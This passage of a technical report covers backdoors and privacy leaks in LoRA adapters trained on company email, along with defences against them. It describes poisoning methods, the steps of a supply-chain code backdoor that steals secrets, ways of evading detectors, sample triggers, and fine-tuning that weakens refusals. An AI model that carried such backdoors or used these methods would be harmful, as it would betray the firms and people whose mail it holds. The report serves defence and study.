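Here λ is the share of the change that comes from the poisoned examples. The backdoor part points in much the same direction for every affected participant, so it adds up when the server combines the copies, while random noise differs between participants and partly cancels out. With ten affected firms, averaging leaves the backdoor part at full strength but reduces independent noise to about a third of its original level.

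In the experiments, ten participants trained rank-4 adapters for 7-billion-weight models to answer factual questions. One trigger was the word "Firstly". When the poison was spread evenly, the attack success rate exceeded 70% with 2% of the data poisoned and was near 95% with 6%. Concentrated poison was less effective. When one of the ten participants had poison in 10% of its data, the backdoor worked less than 1% of the time. With four such participants, it worked more than 60% of the time, although their poison would make up about 4% of all the data if every participant had the same amount of data.

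This matters for mail because a spammer can easily send the same text to every firm in a group. The spammer would still have to get that text into the firms' replies, but a request to "confirm with the text below" might work on a few clerks at each firm.

Zhao and colleagues tested three defences. Two kept the attack success rate near zero as long as fewer than half the participants were affected, but all three failed once most were. These results are less bleak than the paper's abstract, which calls existing methods "fundamentally ineffective". The defences are designed to detect a suspicious minority, so poison that reaches nearly everybody is the hardest case for them. In *ProtegoFed*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) propose looking for individual poisoned examples instead. Their method analyses how each example would change the weights and compares the suspicious groups across participants.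 A firm in a federated scheme should also clean its own mail before training, since no one else can do it.

### Honest mail that weakens refusals

The safety alignment drift described earlier can happen even when nobody has poisoned the data. Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences under common conditions and found that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples could weaken the safety training of instruction-tuned models (those already trained to act as assistants). The weakened models may stop refusing some harmful requests or start refusing harmless ones.

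Mail could plausibly have this effect because it contains few refusals. A clerk who receives an improper request may phone, ask a manager or not answer, none of which adds a reply to the training set. Most of the remaining examples show an employee doing what a message asked. An adapter trained on them might make the model more willing to draft a reply that gives out a colleague's home address. Li and colleagues' finding means that a developer can't assume a clean dataset will produce a safe adapter, though it doesn't establish that mail has this effect.

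One possible remedy is to add examples in which the reply declines an improper request. Souly and colleagues' training sets included as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. Their models continued to refuse when the trigger was absent, but they also learned the backdoor. The study wasn't testing this remedy, however. Somebody at the firm would have to write suitable refusals, and too many could make the tool reject ordinary requests.

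Li and colleagues also found that how well a defence worked depended on the model and its earlier safety training. Alder & Finch should therefore compare its own base model's refusals with the adapter on and off, and repeat the comparison whenever it retrains the adapter.

### Filtering the data and what it costs

Each of the main safeguards blocks a particular route and loses some useful data or adds work:

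| Safeguard | What it helps to keep out | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train only on text the user wrote | Forwarded mail, pasted wording and automatic replies | Loses approved templates and needs records of what the user typed |
| Strip quotations | Outsiders' text below or inside a reply | Can make answers written between the lines unintelligible |
| Cap the examples per correspondent | Repeated poison from one sender | Loses most replies to the firm's busiest contacts |
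| Exclude unedited machine drafts | Bad text that a user accepted | Loses many of the tool's most successful drafts |
| Wait a month before training on a message | Replies from a hijacked account that the firm discovers in time | The adapter is always a month out of date |

A sent folder doesn't record which words the user typed and which they pasted. The firm can know this only if its mail program logs it as the user writes. Without such a log, the export program can at least drop forwarded messages, automatic replies and any passage that appears in many employees' mail. If the firm wants the adapter to learn its approved templates, someone can check them and add them separately.

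Stripping quotations by looking for quotation marks and lines such as "On Tuesday, Mary wrote" is unreliable, because the sender can influence the layout. A safer method is to compare the reply with the earlier messages in the thread and remove any long run of words they share. This also removes confirmation wording that a supplier asked the clerk to paste, but not text the clerk copied from a different thread or a website.

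To exclude unedited drafts, the tool has to save each draft and compare it with the message the user sent. Edited drafts are harder to judge because a clerk who changes only the greeting has hardly reviewed the rest, so the firm might require a minimum amount of rewriting. The more employees rely on the tool, the fewer replies will be suitable for training. Those that remain will also come disproportionately from cases where the tool did badly, so they may not be typical of the firm's mail.

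These rules are all about where text came from. Alder & Finch can also search the training data for harmful replies. The developer can't guess every trigger, but knows that no reply should accept new bank details without a phone call. A program can find every training pair that mentions bank details, and a person can then read them. If 2% of 900 pairs mention bank details, that person has 18 to read. The same search could cover payment links, passwords and requests for personal data. It would miss any kind of harmful reply that nobody had thought to look for.

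### How many senders an attacker would need

A firm that caps the number of training examples it takes from each correspondent can calculate how many senders an attacker would need. With a cap of three, an attacker who needs 25 poisoned examples must use nine senders. If 15 examples were enough, as they nearly always were for Lelle's 7-billion-weight model, the attacker would need five.

The cap removes a lot of the training data. If the accounts office has sent 6,000 replies to 300 correspondents, a cap of three per correspondent leaves at most 900. Reducing the cap to one would force the attacker to find 25 senders but leave the firm with at most 300 examples.

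An attacker can easily pose as nine senders if the firm counts email addresses, because anyone can create them for free. Counting domains (the part of an address after the @ sign) is a little better, but an attacker can buy several of those too. Alder & Finch could instead train only on replies to suppliers it has already paid. The attacker would then have to become nine real suppliers or break into the email accounts of nine existing ones. Replies to new suppliers would be left out of the training data, so the adapter might draft worse replies to them.

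The calculation assumes that an outsider can get the desired text into three replies from each sender. Most of the outsider's messages will fail, because the clerk writes a normal answer or the cleaning program removes the text. But an attacker inside a clerk's account can reply to nine honest suppliers three times each without exceeding the cap. A limit on examples per employee would not help much either, because one clerk normally contributes far more than 25 replies. The waiting period and the search for dangerous replies protect better against this attacker.

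### Undoing a poisoned training run

The firm should keep a dated record of every dataset, listing the messages in it, who wrote them and which version of the adapter was trained on it. A list of message identifiers takes up little space, but the firm can rebuild the dataset from it only while the messages still exist. Storing full copies is more reliable, but it creates another archive of private mail to protect and to search whenever someone asks for a deletion.

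Further training on clean mail does not reliably repair a poisoned adapter. When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining models on clean text, a backdoor that made the models switch languages weakened slowly. A new adapter should therefore start from the untouched base model and a clean dataset, not from the previous adapter.

Suppose Alder & Finch retrains on the first day of each month and learns on 20 June that an attacker has been using a clerk's account since 2 May. The 1 June adapter may be poisoned. The firm can restore the 1 May version the same day, then train a replacement without anything sent from that account since 2 May. If it had waited a month before using each message, the 1 June adapter would have been trained on nothing sent after 1 May, and the attacker's replies would not yet have reached any adapter.

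## Keeping private messages from leaking out of adapters

An adapter trained on clean mail can still leak that mail to the wrong person. How likely this is depends on how often a detail appears in the training data, how the developer trains the adapter and how much the person asking already knows.

### How an adapter memorises a phone number

For most words in a reply, an adapter can reduce the loss by learning general patterns. For example, "attached" is likely to follow "please find" in any office's mail. But no pattern predicts a client's phone number. If the base model gives each digit a probability of 1 in 10, it gives a particular seven-digit number a probability of 1 in 10 million. Training can only reduce the loss on those digits by storing them. Once each digit has a probability of 95%, the model will write the whole number about 70% of the time when given the same preceding words.

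Adapters are large enough to store private details from messages. A ten-digit number takes up about 33 bits, and a 35 MB adapter file contains 280 million bits. An adapter can also store a salary, an unusual phrase or a name beside a diagnosis.

If the developer computes the loss only on employees' replies, the employees' own words are the most exposed, along with anything they copied.

### Recognising a message and recovering one

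An attacker uses membership inference to find out whether a text they already have was in the training data, and extraction to recover training text they don't have.

A simple form of membership inference compares the model's average loss per token on a text with the adapter off and on:

score = loss with the base model alone − loss with the adapter

Suppose the adapter reduces the loss on one email from 3.0 to 2.1 and on a similar email from 3.0 to 2.7. The adapter has learned the firm's style, which lowers the loss on both, but the larger drop suggests that the first email was in the training data.

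Ran, He and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Leak*, tried fifteen such attacks on LoRA adapters for three older models, the largest of which was Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The training data were news articles, chatbot conversations or medical exam questions. Each test used 512 examples from the training data and 512 others from the same source. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a random training example scores higher than a random example from outside the training set, so guessing gives 0.5.

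After three passes through the data, the best attack on Llama 2 scored 0.765 on news, 0.721 on conversations and 0.775 on medical questions. The same attack scored 0.735, 0.687 and 0.689 respectively without the base model for comparison. Anyone who has the adapter can usually get the base model too, since the configuration names it.

An AUC of 0.775 means that the attack ranks the wrong example higher in more than a fifth of pairs, so one score is poor evidence about a single email. The attack could be more useful when only a few versions of a text are possible. Someone who knew a firm's standard grievance letter could fill in each employee's name in turn and see which version scored best. If it worked, this would extract the name, but Ran and colleagues did not test texts that differ so little.

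The clearest evidence on extraction from mail comes from Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*. They used emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose mail became public. Their training set had 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 target samples containing phone numbers, some of which they repeated up to five times. They trained rank-16 adapters for three passes, then gave each model the text before a phone number and let it continue. The table shows how often it wrote exactly the right number, depending on how many copies of the sample were in the training data:

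| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

The paper gives no scores for the models before fine-tuning, and they may already have seen some Enron mail. This earlier exposure probably explains little of the result. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) tested a different kind of model and reports near-zero extraction of Enron mail before fine-tuning. After full fine-tuning, 18% to 35% of what the attacks extracted was correct.

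Wang and Li (2025), in *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage*, reached a much more reassuring conclusion about LoRA. They fine-tuned GPT-2 models on scientific papers for ten passes, generated 1,000 texts from each model without a prompt, and ran a plagiarism detector on the output. The LoRA models copied almost nothing, even when each paper appeared 20 times in the training data. With full fine-tuning and the same repetition, the detector found paraphrased training text in more than half the output. *SOFT* (2025) also found that LoRA protected privacy better than full fine-tuning.

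These results are compatible. A model given no prompt can write about anything, so 1,000 texts may never touch on a particular private detail, whereas Al Sahili and colleagues used prompts that ended just before the detail. LoRA therefore seems to make accidental copying rarer, but it offers much less protection against somebody who knows how a message begins, as a colleague or correspondent often does.

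### Which attacks need the adapter file

| Attack | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|
| Membership inference, as in *LoRA-Leak* | The adapter file, the base model and the text to check |
| Extraction with known preceding text | Permission to send prompts and read the output |
| Checking whether an extracted number is genuine | The probabilities the model gave to its output, from the file or from a service that reports them |
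| Generating text without a known opening | Permission to send prompts and read the output |

The third attack makes the second more dangerous because it helps an attacker tell which results are correct. Al Sahili and colleagues found that the model's confidence separated correct phone numbers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.91. This check is harder if the mail tool returns only text. Returning only text also blocks Ran and colleagues' attacks, unless someone gets the adapter file.

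Someone who steals the adapter file can run all four attacks on their own computer, where the firm can't limit or log their queries. A firm should therefore give an adapter at least the same access rules and backup protection as the mail used to train it, and should never put it on a public hub. If the file leaks, the firm should respond as it would to a leak of the mailbox.

### Secrets stolen through a base model's code

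In ordinary extraction, the attacker relies on whatever the adapter happened to memorise. In April 2026, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, showed how an attacker can make it memorise the most valuable details. The victim is a firm that fine-tunes a model on its own computers and assumes that this keeps its data private. The attacker publishes the base model together with program code that the firm must run to load it. The attack then works as follows:

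1. During training, the code searches the text passing through the model for strings that look like passwords, phone numbers or card numbers.
2. It gives each string an identifier and trains the adapter to reveal the string when a query contains that identifier. It repeats this hidden training several times and keeps it out of the loss that the firm sees.
3. After the firm puts the model into service, the attacker sends the queries one by one. Each answer includes a check code, which separates real secrets from invented ones.

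With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the attack recovered 98.4% of the synthetic secrets planted in programming data, 100% of those planted in medical questions and 99.1% of about 850 planted in Enron emails.

These success rates apply only to training without differential privacy, which limits how much each training example can influence the model. When the firm properly enforced differential privacy, the success rate fell to 0%. Li, Zhou and colleagues say that malicious code could detect it and switch it off, but they don't report testing this.

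The attack also depends on the hidden repetition. Without it, success on the medical data fell from 99.75% to zero. The attack worked even though the secrets appeared only in the inputs, because the malicious code creates its own training examples. Training only on employees' replies would therefore not protect a firm.

The best defence is to choose a base model that standard software can load without the publisher's code. This rules out many popular models. In the researchers' survey, nearly half of the top 60 text-generation models on Hugging Face required permission to run such code. Checking the code is less reliable. Four security scanners raised no alerts, and none of 20 reviews by Google's Gemini 3 Pro mentioned poisoning or data theft. However, the one review that the paper prints rated the code's manipulation of the training process a high risk to data integrity, which might have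 been enough to stop a careful engineer from using the model.

The attacker must also be able to query the finished model. Collecting 850 secrets would take nearly 900 oddly worded queries, which a firm that monitors its tool could notice. If employees must approve the tool's draft replies, an outsider who emailed these queries would see the answers only if an employee sent them.

An older attack, described in *Privacy Backdoors*, hides a backdoor in the base model's weights instead of its code and can reconstruct individual training examples. It works even when training uses loose differential privacy. The firm therefore needs a base model from a publisher it trusts as well as clean code.

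### When colleagues share an adapter

Suppose Alder & Finch trains an organisation adapter on everything its twelve-person accounts office has sent. In March, Nadia writes to her manager: "As agreed, my salary from April will be £43,750." Three later messages in the thread quote this line, and the cleaning program fails to remove the quotations. The figure is now in four training targets, so three passes through the data train the model on it twelve times.

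In May, a colleague called Owen starts an email to the same manager with "As agreed, my salary from April will be" and asks the tool to finish it. The tool fills in £43,750. Owen has done nothing improper, and he may think the model made the number up. But he could add Nadia's name and ask for ten more drafts, and if the same figure keeps appearing, it is probably real.

In the phone-number experiment, when there were four copies, an attacker who had the exact preceding text could extract the number 65% to 90% of the time. Owen happened to use Nadia's exact sentence. His chances would be lower with other wording, but the experiment doesn't show by how much.

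Owen has no permission to open Nadia's mailbox, and a tool that searched only his own mail could not have found her salary. The adapter bypasses that restriction because it uses a single set of weights for all twelve people. The software can't tell which employee's message a draft came from, so it can't check whether Owen may see that message.

The firm could have avoided the problem by training the adapter only on messages that all its users are allowed to read. An adapter that answers suppliers needs only replies to suppliers as training data, so the firm should have left out Nadia's message to her manager.

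A feature adapter trained on customers' mail is the most exposed design, because strangers at other firms can query it. A per-user adapter is less exposed, because normally only its owner can query it. It can still leak through the messages its owner sends, for example by putting one client's price into a quotation for another. It could also expose the owner's mail to a colleague if the server loaded the wrong adapter.

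### Training so that less can leak

Redaction replaces private details with placeholders before training. The adapter then learns to write "[phone]", and the tool can fill in the number from the user's address book. Programs can find details with a regular format quite reliably. Li, Zhou and colleagues' malicious code used rules that found 98.9% of the contact details and credentials in 18,302 Enron messages that weren't used to design them. A firm could use similar rules to protect messages. But the researchers identified the details to be found with other pattern-matching rules, so the figure doesn't cover sentences such as "my operation is on Tuesday". Redaction can also remove too much. Only 19.5% of the passages that the code flagged as postal addresses contained one.

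Removing duplicates helps, but the phone-number experiment suggests that a third or more of the details that appear only once may still leak. The firm must count repeated details as well as repeated messages, because a mobile number in an employee's signature may appear in 300 emails, no two of which are the same.

More passes through the data make leaks worse. In Ran and colleagues' tests, the best membership inference attack came close to an AUC of 1.0 after ten passes. The loss on new text first fell and then rose, so stopping early can improve both privacy and quality. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) mentions as a side observation that joining several examples into one long training sequence, which is easy to try, sharply reduced memorisation with LoRA.

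Dropout, which randomly disables part of the network at each training step, is another easy precaution. Ran and colleagues found that a dropout rate of 95% reduced the best AUC for membership inference by up to 0.154 with little loss of quality. Leaving certain layers unadapted had a similar effect. They tested only membership inference, so there is less evidence that either method prevents extraction. Al Sahili and colleagues used 5% dropout and still recovered many phone numbers.

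Alder & Finch can measure leakage by planting 100 invented phone numbers in the training data, then prompting the adapter with the text that precedes each one. If it reproduces none of them, the true leak rate for similar details is probably below 3%. The test doesn't measure what attackers with better methods could extract.

### Differential privacy and its cost

Differential privacy is the only safeguard here with a mathematical guarantee. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one entry, such as one email. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set O of possible adapters:

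Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

Differential privacy limits how much adding or removing one email from the training data can change the probability of any training result. The probability can change by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a very small allowance δ. A smaller ε, known as the privacy budget, gives stronger protection. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10. The usual method, DP-SGD, limits how far each example can move the weights and adds random noise to every update.

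Ran and colleagues measured the cost for Llama 2. The table shows the average loss per token on new text, where lower is better:

| Training data | No differential privacy | ε = 10 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 | Increase in training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 1.098 | 1.223 | 1.256 | 1.969 | 31 times |
| Chatbot conversations | 1.041 | 1.080 | 1.093 | 1.255 | 7 times |
| Medical questions | 0.950 | 1.090 | 1.134 | 1.473 | 11 times |

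For news, the model's typical probability for the correct next token fell from 33% to 29% with a privacy budget of ε = 10, and to 14% with ε = 0.1. The best attack's AUC was at most 0.54 at ε = 10, where 0.5 is chance, and smaller budgets barely lowered it. A loose budget therefore stopped these attacks with a moderate loss of quality, although its formal privacy guarantee is weak.

The severity of these drawbacks depends on the method, so Ran and colleagues seem to go too far in calling differential privacy impractical in general. *Privacy Enhanced PEFT* (2026) trained on Enron mail and found that an adapter with fewer weights than LoRA lost less quality at every privacy budget tested. *LoRA and Privacy* (2026) argues that a low rank can itself help by giving a smaller ε than full fine-tuning for the same amount of noise.

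For mail, the developer also has to decide what counts as one entry. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) uses one document, which makes sense if each document belongs to a different person. In a mailbox, though, one person writes hundreds of messages. If each message is an entry, Nadia's salary, which appears in four messages, gets weaker protection, equivalent to a privacy budget four times as large. To protect everything Nadia wrote, the developer must treat all her messages as one entry, but twelve employees are far too few to hide one person's contribution without ruining the adapter.

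The same paper says that differentially private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets and large batches. It is therefore a poor fit for an adapter trained on the mail of one user or a small office. A vendor that trains a single adapter for a feature on mail from thousands of customers has enough data to use it and the strongest reason to do so.

### Encryption and deletion

Encrypting each user's adapter with its own key protects the files if somebody steals a disk or a backup. The server has to decrypt the adapter to use it, so encryption doesn't stop someone from extracting private messages through prompts. Encryption also makes deletion easier, because when an employee leaves, the firm can destroy that employee's key and make every encrypted copy of the adapter unreadable, including copies in old backups. The employee's words may still survive in a colleague's adapter if the colleague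 quoted them.

Removing Nadia's data from the organisation adapter is much harder because no part of the file comes only from her messages. Each training step changes the same matrices, often using several employees' messages at once, and every later step builds on the result. Subtracting her contribution would not work because the later steps would have been different without it. The dependable method is to train a new adapter from the base model without her messages. The firm should then repeat its leakage test, because removing one person's details may change what the model memorises about others. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) investigates this possibility.

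Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to have their personal data erased in some circumstances, such as when an organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The right has exceptions, such as for data the organisation must keep by law. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request.

The regulation covers information about identifiable people, though it doesn't mention model weights. The test for whether somebody is identifiable considers all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use to identify them. If a few prompts can recover a phone number and the name beside it, a firm will struggle to argue that its adapter contains no personal data. The firm should plan to erase people's data from its adapters as well as from its mailboxes.

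Retraining every month, as Alder & Finch does, would usually remove a person's messages from the current adapter in time. But the firm also keeps earlier versions so that it can recover from poisoning, and those versions still contain whatever the person asked it to erase. It should keep only a few of them and delete any whose training data included the erased messages. Otherwise, an old adapter restored after an attack could still reveal Nadia's salary.

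## Testing an adapter for hidden behaviour before release

An adapter could contain a backdoor even if it has a valid signature or Alder & Finch trained it on mail the firm cleaned itself. Before release, the firm can check for one by sending the model unusual messages and watching for a change in behaviour, or by examining the adapter's weights. Both approaches have given perfect results in some experiments and failed in others.

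### Why an ordinary test set misses a backdoor

A test set of typical messages will rarely contain the trigger. If one supplier message in 10,000 mentions the Larkfield schedule, a test with 500 messages has only a 5% chance of including one. If it did include one, the tester would see one bad draft in addition to the 20 or so that a harmless adapter would also produce, and would probably treat it as an ordinary mistake.

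A backdoor also barely changes an adapter's accuracy on clean inputs. In Lelle's experiment, an adapter whose backdoor worked every time made only one more error on the 116 ordinary test prompts than an adapter trained on clean data.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), a small poisoned model still answered about 88% of simple factual questions correctly, but it accepted nearly every wrong answer the user suggested if the question began with "Quartz ledger:".

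### Probing with possible triggers

A tester who doesn't know the trigger can try many phrases and see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. Lelle calls these phrases probes. In the experiment, the tester puts a probe in front of each of 60 malicious prompts and calculates r, the share that the adapter wrongly labels benign. With m probes, this gives two statistics:

mean attack rate = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₘ) / m

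outlier gap = the largest r − mean attack rate

If one probe out of 20 makes the adapter fail on 60% of the prompts and the others have no effect, the mean attack rate is only 3%, but the outlier gap is 57 points. If all 20 probes cause failures 60% of the time, the mean is 60% and the gap is zero. The outlier gap therefore helps to find backdoors that respond to one narrow phrase, while the mean attack rate helps to find those that respond to many.

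Recall and AUC measure how well such a detector works. Recall is the share of poisoned adapters that it flags at a chosen threshold. The previous section used AUC for membership inference. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so a detector that separates the two groups perfectly has an AUC of 1.

Lelle tested 30 poisoned adapters and four clean ones, all for the smaller Qwen model, and set each threshold just high enough to flag none of the clean ones. The trigger was again the RFC citation:

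| Probes | AUC, outlier gap | AUC, mean attack rate | Recall with no false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21, including the trigger | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% for both |
| 20, without the trigger but with five other RFC citations | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% for both |
| 15, with no RFC citations | 0.908 | 0.925 | 83% and 87% |

The tester didn't need the exact trigger because the backdoor also responded to other RFC numbers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the original trigger could set off harmful replies and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference.

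Without any RFC citations, the probes missed only adapters trained on 15 to 19 poisoned examples, whose backdoors worked 31% to 56% of the time on average.

A tester may need a lot of luck to find a phrase close to the trigger. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows 27 trillion different three-token phrases, too many to try them all. Lelle's results were much worse with a second trigger, "system override authorized by admin token A7X". When no probe resembled it, three poisoned adapters had outlier gaps of 0.019, 0.025 and 0.031, while a clean one had 0.029. The mean attack rate clearly flagged two of the three poisoned adapters, and the third was on the threshold. The probes included other claims of authority, which a tester might have expected to be close enough to the trigger.

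The thresholds did work on other base models. Lelle applied them unchanged to seven adapters for a larger Qwen model and four for a small Llama model, using probes that included other RFC citations. All eleven verdicts were correct, though only two of those adapters were clean.

An adapter that drafts email is harder to probe than Lelle's, which could misbehave in only one way that mattered, by labelling a malicious prompt benign. A drafting adapter could accept a payment change, leak a price, add a link or call a tool. The tester has to decide which of these to count before calculating anything, and counting accepted payment changes would not reveal a backdoor that leaks prices.

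### Measuring the adapter's weights

Weight inspection doesn't require the tester to guess a trigger or run the model. Lelle starts with the typical size of the change that the adapter makes to each matrix. For a matrix with d rows and k columns, this is:

s = √(sum of the squares of all entries in BA / (d × k))

The adapters for the smaller Qwen model changed 196 matrices, which gives 196 values of s. The detector uses their standard deviation, a measure of how unevenly the adapter spreads its changes. The calculation takes less than a second on an ordinary processor.

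On the same 34 adapters, this statistic had an AUC of 1.000. It also detected the six poisoned adapters that one or both of the probing statistics had missed when there were no RFC citations. But the margin was small. Multiplied by 10,000, the clean adapters' values ran from 1.024 to 1.052 and the poisoned ones' from 1.062 to 1.119. The gap between the groups is about a third of the spread among the four clean adapters, so testing a few more clean adapters might have closed it.

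With the 7-billion-weight Qwen model, the AUC fell to 0.65 on four clean and 19 poisoned adapters. On this model, the random values that training starts from affected the statistic more than the poison did. Poisoning shifted the average by only a quarter of the clean adapters' standard deviation, compared with about four standard deviations on the smaller model. The best of the 19 weight measures Lelle tried had an AUC of 0.70 on the larger model and caught 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without flagging a clean one.

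On the Llama model, the standard deviation also failed, with an AUC of 0.56, but the average of the s values perfectly separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. This is weak evidence because an uninformative measure would rank the three poisoned adapters highest by chance one time in 20, and Lelle had many measures to choose from.

The right threshold also depends on the adapter's rank. The threshold set at rank 16 missed all three poisoned adapters at rank 8 and flagged all three clean adapters at rank 32.

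To use this method, Alder & Finch would have to train several clean adapters on its own base model, at the same rank and for a similar task, and compare the stranger's adapter with them. A firm that can do this could probably use one of its own adapters instead. The method makes more sense for a vendor that trains many similar adapters and wants to spot any that are unusual.

### PEFTGuard: a detector trained on known backdoors

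In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to recognise backdoored adapters from their weights, rather than choosing a statistic by hand. They built a collection of 13,300 clean and backdoored adapters, covering seven base models and several kinds of attack. PEFTGuard multiplies B by A before classifying an adapter, because the product has the same shape whatever the adapter's rank. For one Llama 2 model, the network receives 64 matrices, each 4096 × 4096.

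PEFTGuard classified 98% to 100% of adapters correctly on every base model tested when the training and test adapters came from the same kind of attack. The tester needs the adapter as a separate file, but doesn't need its training data or any knowledge of the trigger. The main requirement is a set of labelled adapters for the same base model. In one test, 100 adapters were enough for 97% accuracy, and 200 were enough for 100%. A base model with matrices of a different shape needs a new classifier.

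PEFTGuard did much worse on unfamiliar backdoors. A classifier trained on one kind of attack often scored 50% on another, which is no better than guessing. Sun and colleagues raised the score on an unfamiliar attack to between 90% and 95% by training on three other kinds and combining several classifiers. A classifier trained on LoRA adapters also scored 50% on AdaLoRA, a variant that adjusts the rank during training. Its AUC on AdaLoRA was 0.000, meaning it gave every clean adapter a higher suspicion score than every poisoned one.

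An attacker can also train a copy of the detector and adjust a malicious adapter until the copy classifies it as safe. In one version of this attack, PEFTGuard failed to detect 87% of the altered adapters. They still did their normal task with 97% accuracy, but their average attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 57%. Sun and colleagues regard this as a considerable drawback for the attacker, but it may not deter someone who can send another email if the first attempt fails.

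In one test, blending the backdoored weights with those of the original model and training further on clean data reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 7.2%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The test covered only one movie-review adapter, with a fixed sentence as its trigger. A firm that suspects a downloaded adapter should discard it, since it has no reliable way to check that a repair worked.

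### Microsoft's search for the trigger

In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It uses the fact that language models memorise some of their training data, including the poisoned examples:

1. The scanner prompts the model with the special tokens that normally mark the parts of a conversation. A poisoned model may respond with fragments of the examples that created the backdoor.
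2. The scanner picks out phrases from this text that might be triggers.
3. It adds each phrase to other prompts and measures the effect. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make the output much more predictable.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

*Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), the paper behind the scanner, reports that the first step can often recover whole poisoned examples. The recovered phrase can be incomplete, because Microsoft found that part of a trigger often activates the backdoor, and in some models a single token was enough.

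Microsoft's backdoor scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who can only reach a vendor's model over the internet can't use it. It doesn't need labelled examples or knowledge of what the backdoor does. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including some fine-tuned with LoRA. Microsoft reports a low false-positive rate, but its announcement gives no figure.

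According to Microsoft, the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. A backdoor that always adds the same link to a draft would therefore be easier to find than one that accepts new bank details in different words each time.

An outside check suggests that topic triggers are also difficult to detect. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) sampled 512 short outputs from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, without giving the model a topic. Only one output was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The researchers were testing the idea behind the first step, not the complete scanner, and were presenting a method of their own. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on the scanner to find a trigger such as "any message about one building project".

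Someone testing an email adapter often knows which behaviour to worry about but not what would trigger it. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known bad action to a trigger based on meaning. Their methods recovered the triggers of simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

### What a warning means when bad adapters are rare

Suppose that 1 adapter in 1,000 has a backdoor. A detector catches 85% of the bad ones, about the recall of Lelle's probes when none resembled the trigger, and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. Out of 100,000 adapters:

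- 100 are bad, and the detector flags 85 of them;
- 99,900 are clean, and the detector flags 999 of them.

Only 85 of the 1,084 flagged adapters, or about 8%, are bad. The detector performs as specified, but there are so many clean adapters that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the bad ones.

False alarms matter more to a hub than to a firm. A hub with 100,000 adapters would have to investigate about a thousand of them. Alder & Finch might test three adapters a year, and could reject a flagged one without proving it was malicious. The percentage of flagged adapters that are bad also depends on how common bad adapters are, which nobody knows. If 1 in 10 were bad, perhaps because the source was already under suspicion, 90% of the flagged ones would be bad.

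A false-positive rate of 1% is optimistic, because Lelle's "zero false positives" came from only four clean adapters. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all clean adapters would still pass four in a row about 6% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence level, four passes only rule out a false-positive rate above 53%. Lelle also set the thresholds so that none of these four adapters would be flagged, so they were not a fair test of the detector.

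A later result in the same paper shows that the threshold is unreliable. Lelle's limit for the outlier gap was 0.025, but a clean adapter in the second-trigger experiment scored 0.031 on a larger set of probes, so the detector would have flagged it. With 60 test prompts, two wrong answers can produce a gap of that size.

To show with 95% confidence that the false-positive rate is below 1%, a developer would need to test about 300 new clean adapters without a false alarm. The adapters should differ in task, rank and training data, as real ones do. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested a scanner on three bad and five clean models and acknowledges a similar limit. During development, a harmless tutorial on base64, a way of writing binary data as text, caused a false alarm.

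### Backdoors that nobody can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that in some settings no efficient test can find a backdoor. One construction works for any model if the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. The attacker adds a check for a digital signature. If the input contains text signed with the attacker's private key, the model gives the output the attacker wants. Otherwise, it behaves exactly as before. To find an input that triggers the backdoor, the tester would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible.

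A second proof applies even when testers can see the weights and the training data, but only for a narrow class of models. These models transform the input with random numbers, then learn from the result. The attacker alters the random numbers in a way that nobody can distinguish from truly random ones. Both proofs concern classifiers and rest on standard cryptographic assumptions.

Results on cryptographic backdoors don't establish that an attacker can hide one in a LoRA adapter for a language model. The adapter's thin matrices would somehow have to make the model check a signature, and a tester with the file could examine them. Someone who only poisons training data has even less control, because training determines what the adapter learns. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) distinguishes the two kinds of backdoor in its title.

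Experiments with poisoned models support the distinction. A signature check rejects an input if a single character is wrong, whereas the backdoors that Microsoft and Lelle studied responded to incomplete or altered triggers, which gives testers a chance of finding them without the exact trigger. The proofs are still a good reason to distrust a vendor who claims that a scan guarantees the absence of backdoors, especially if the scan only examined the model's replies to messages.

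### A release test for an email tool

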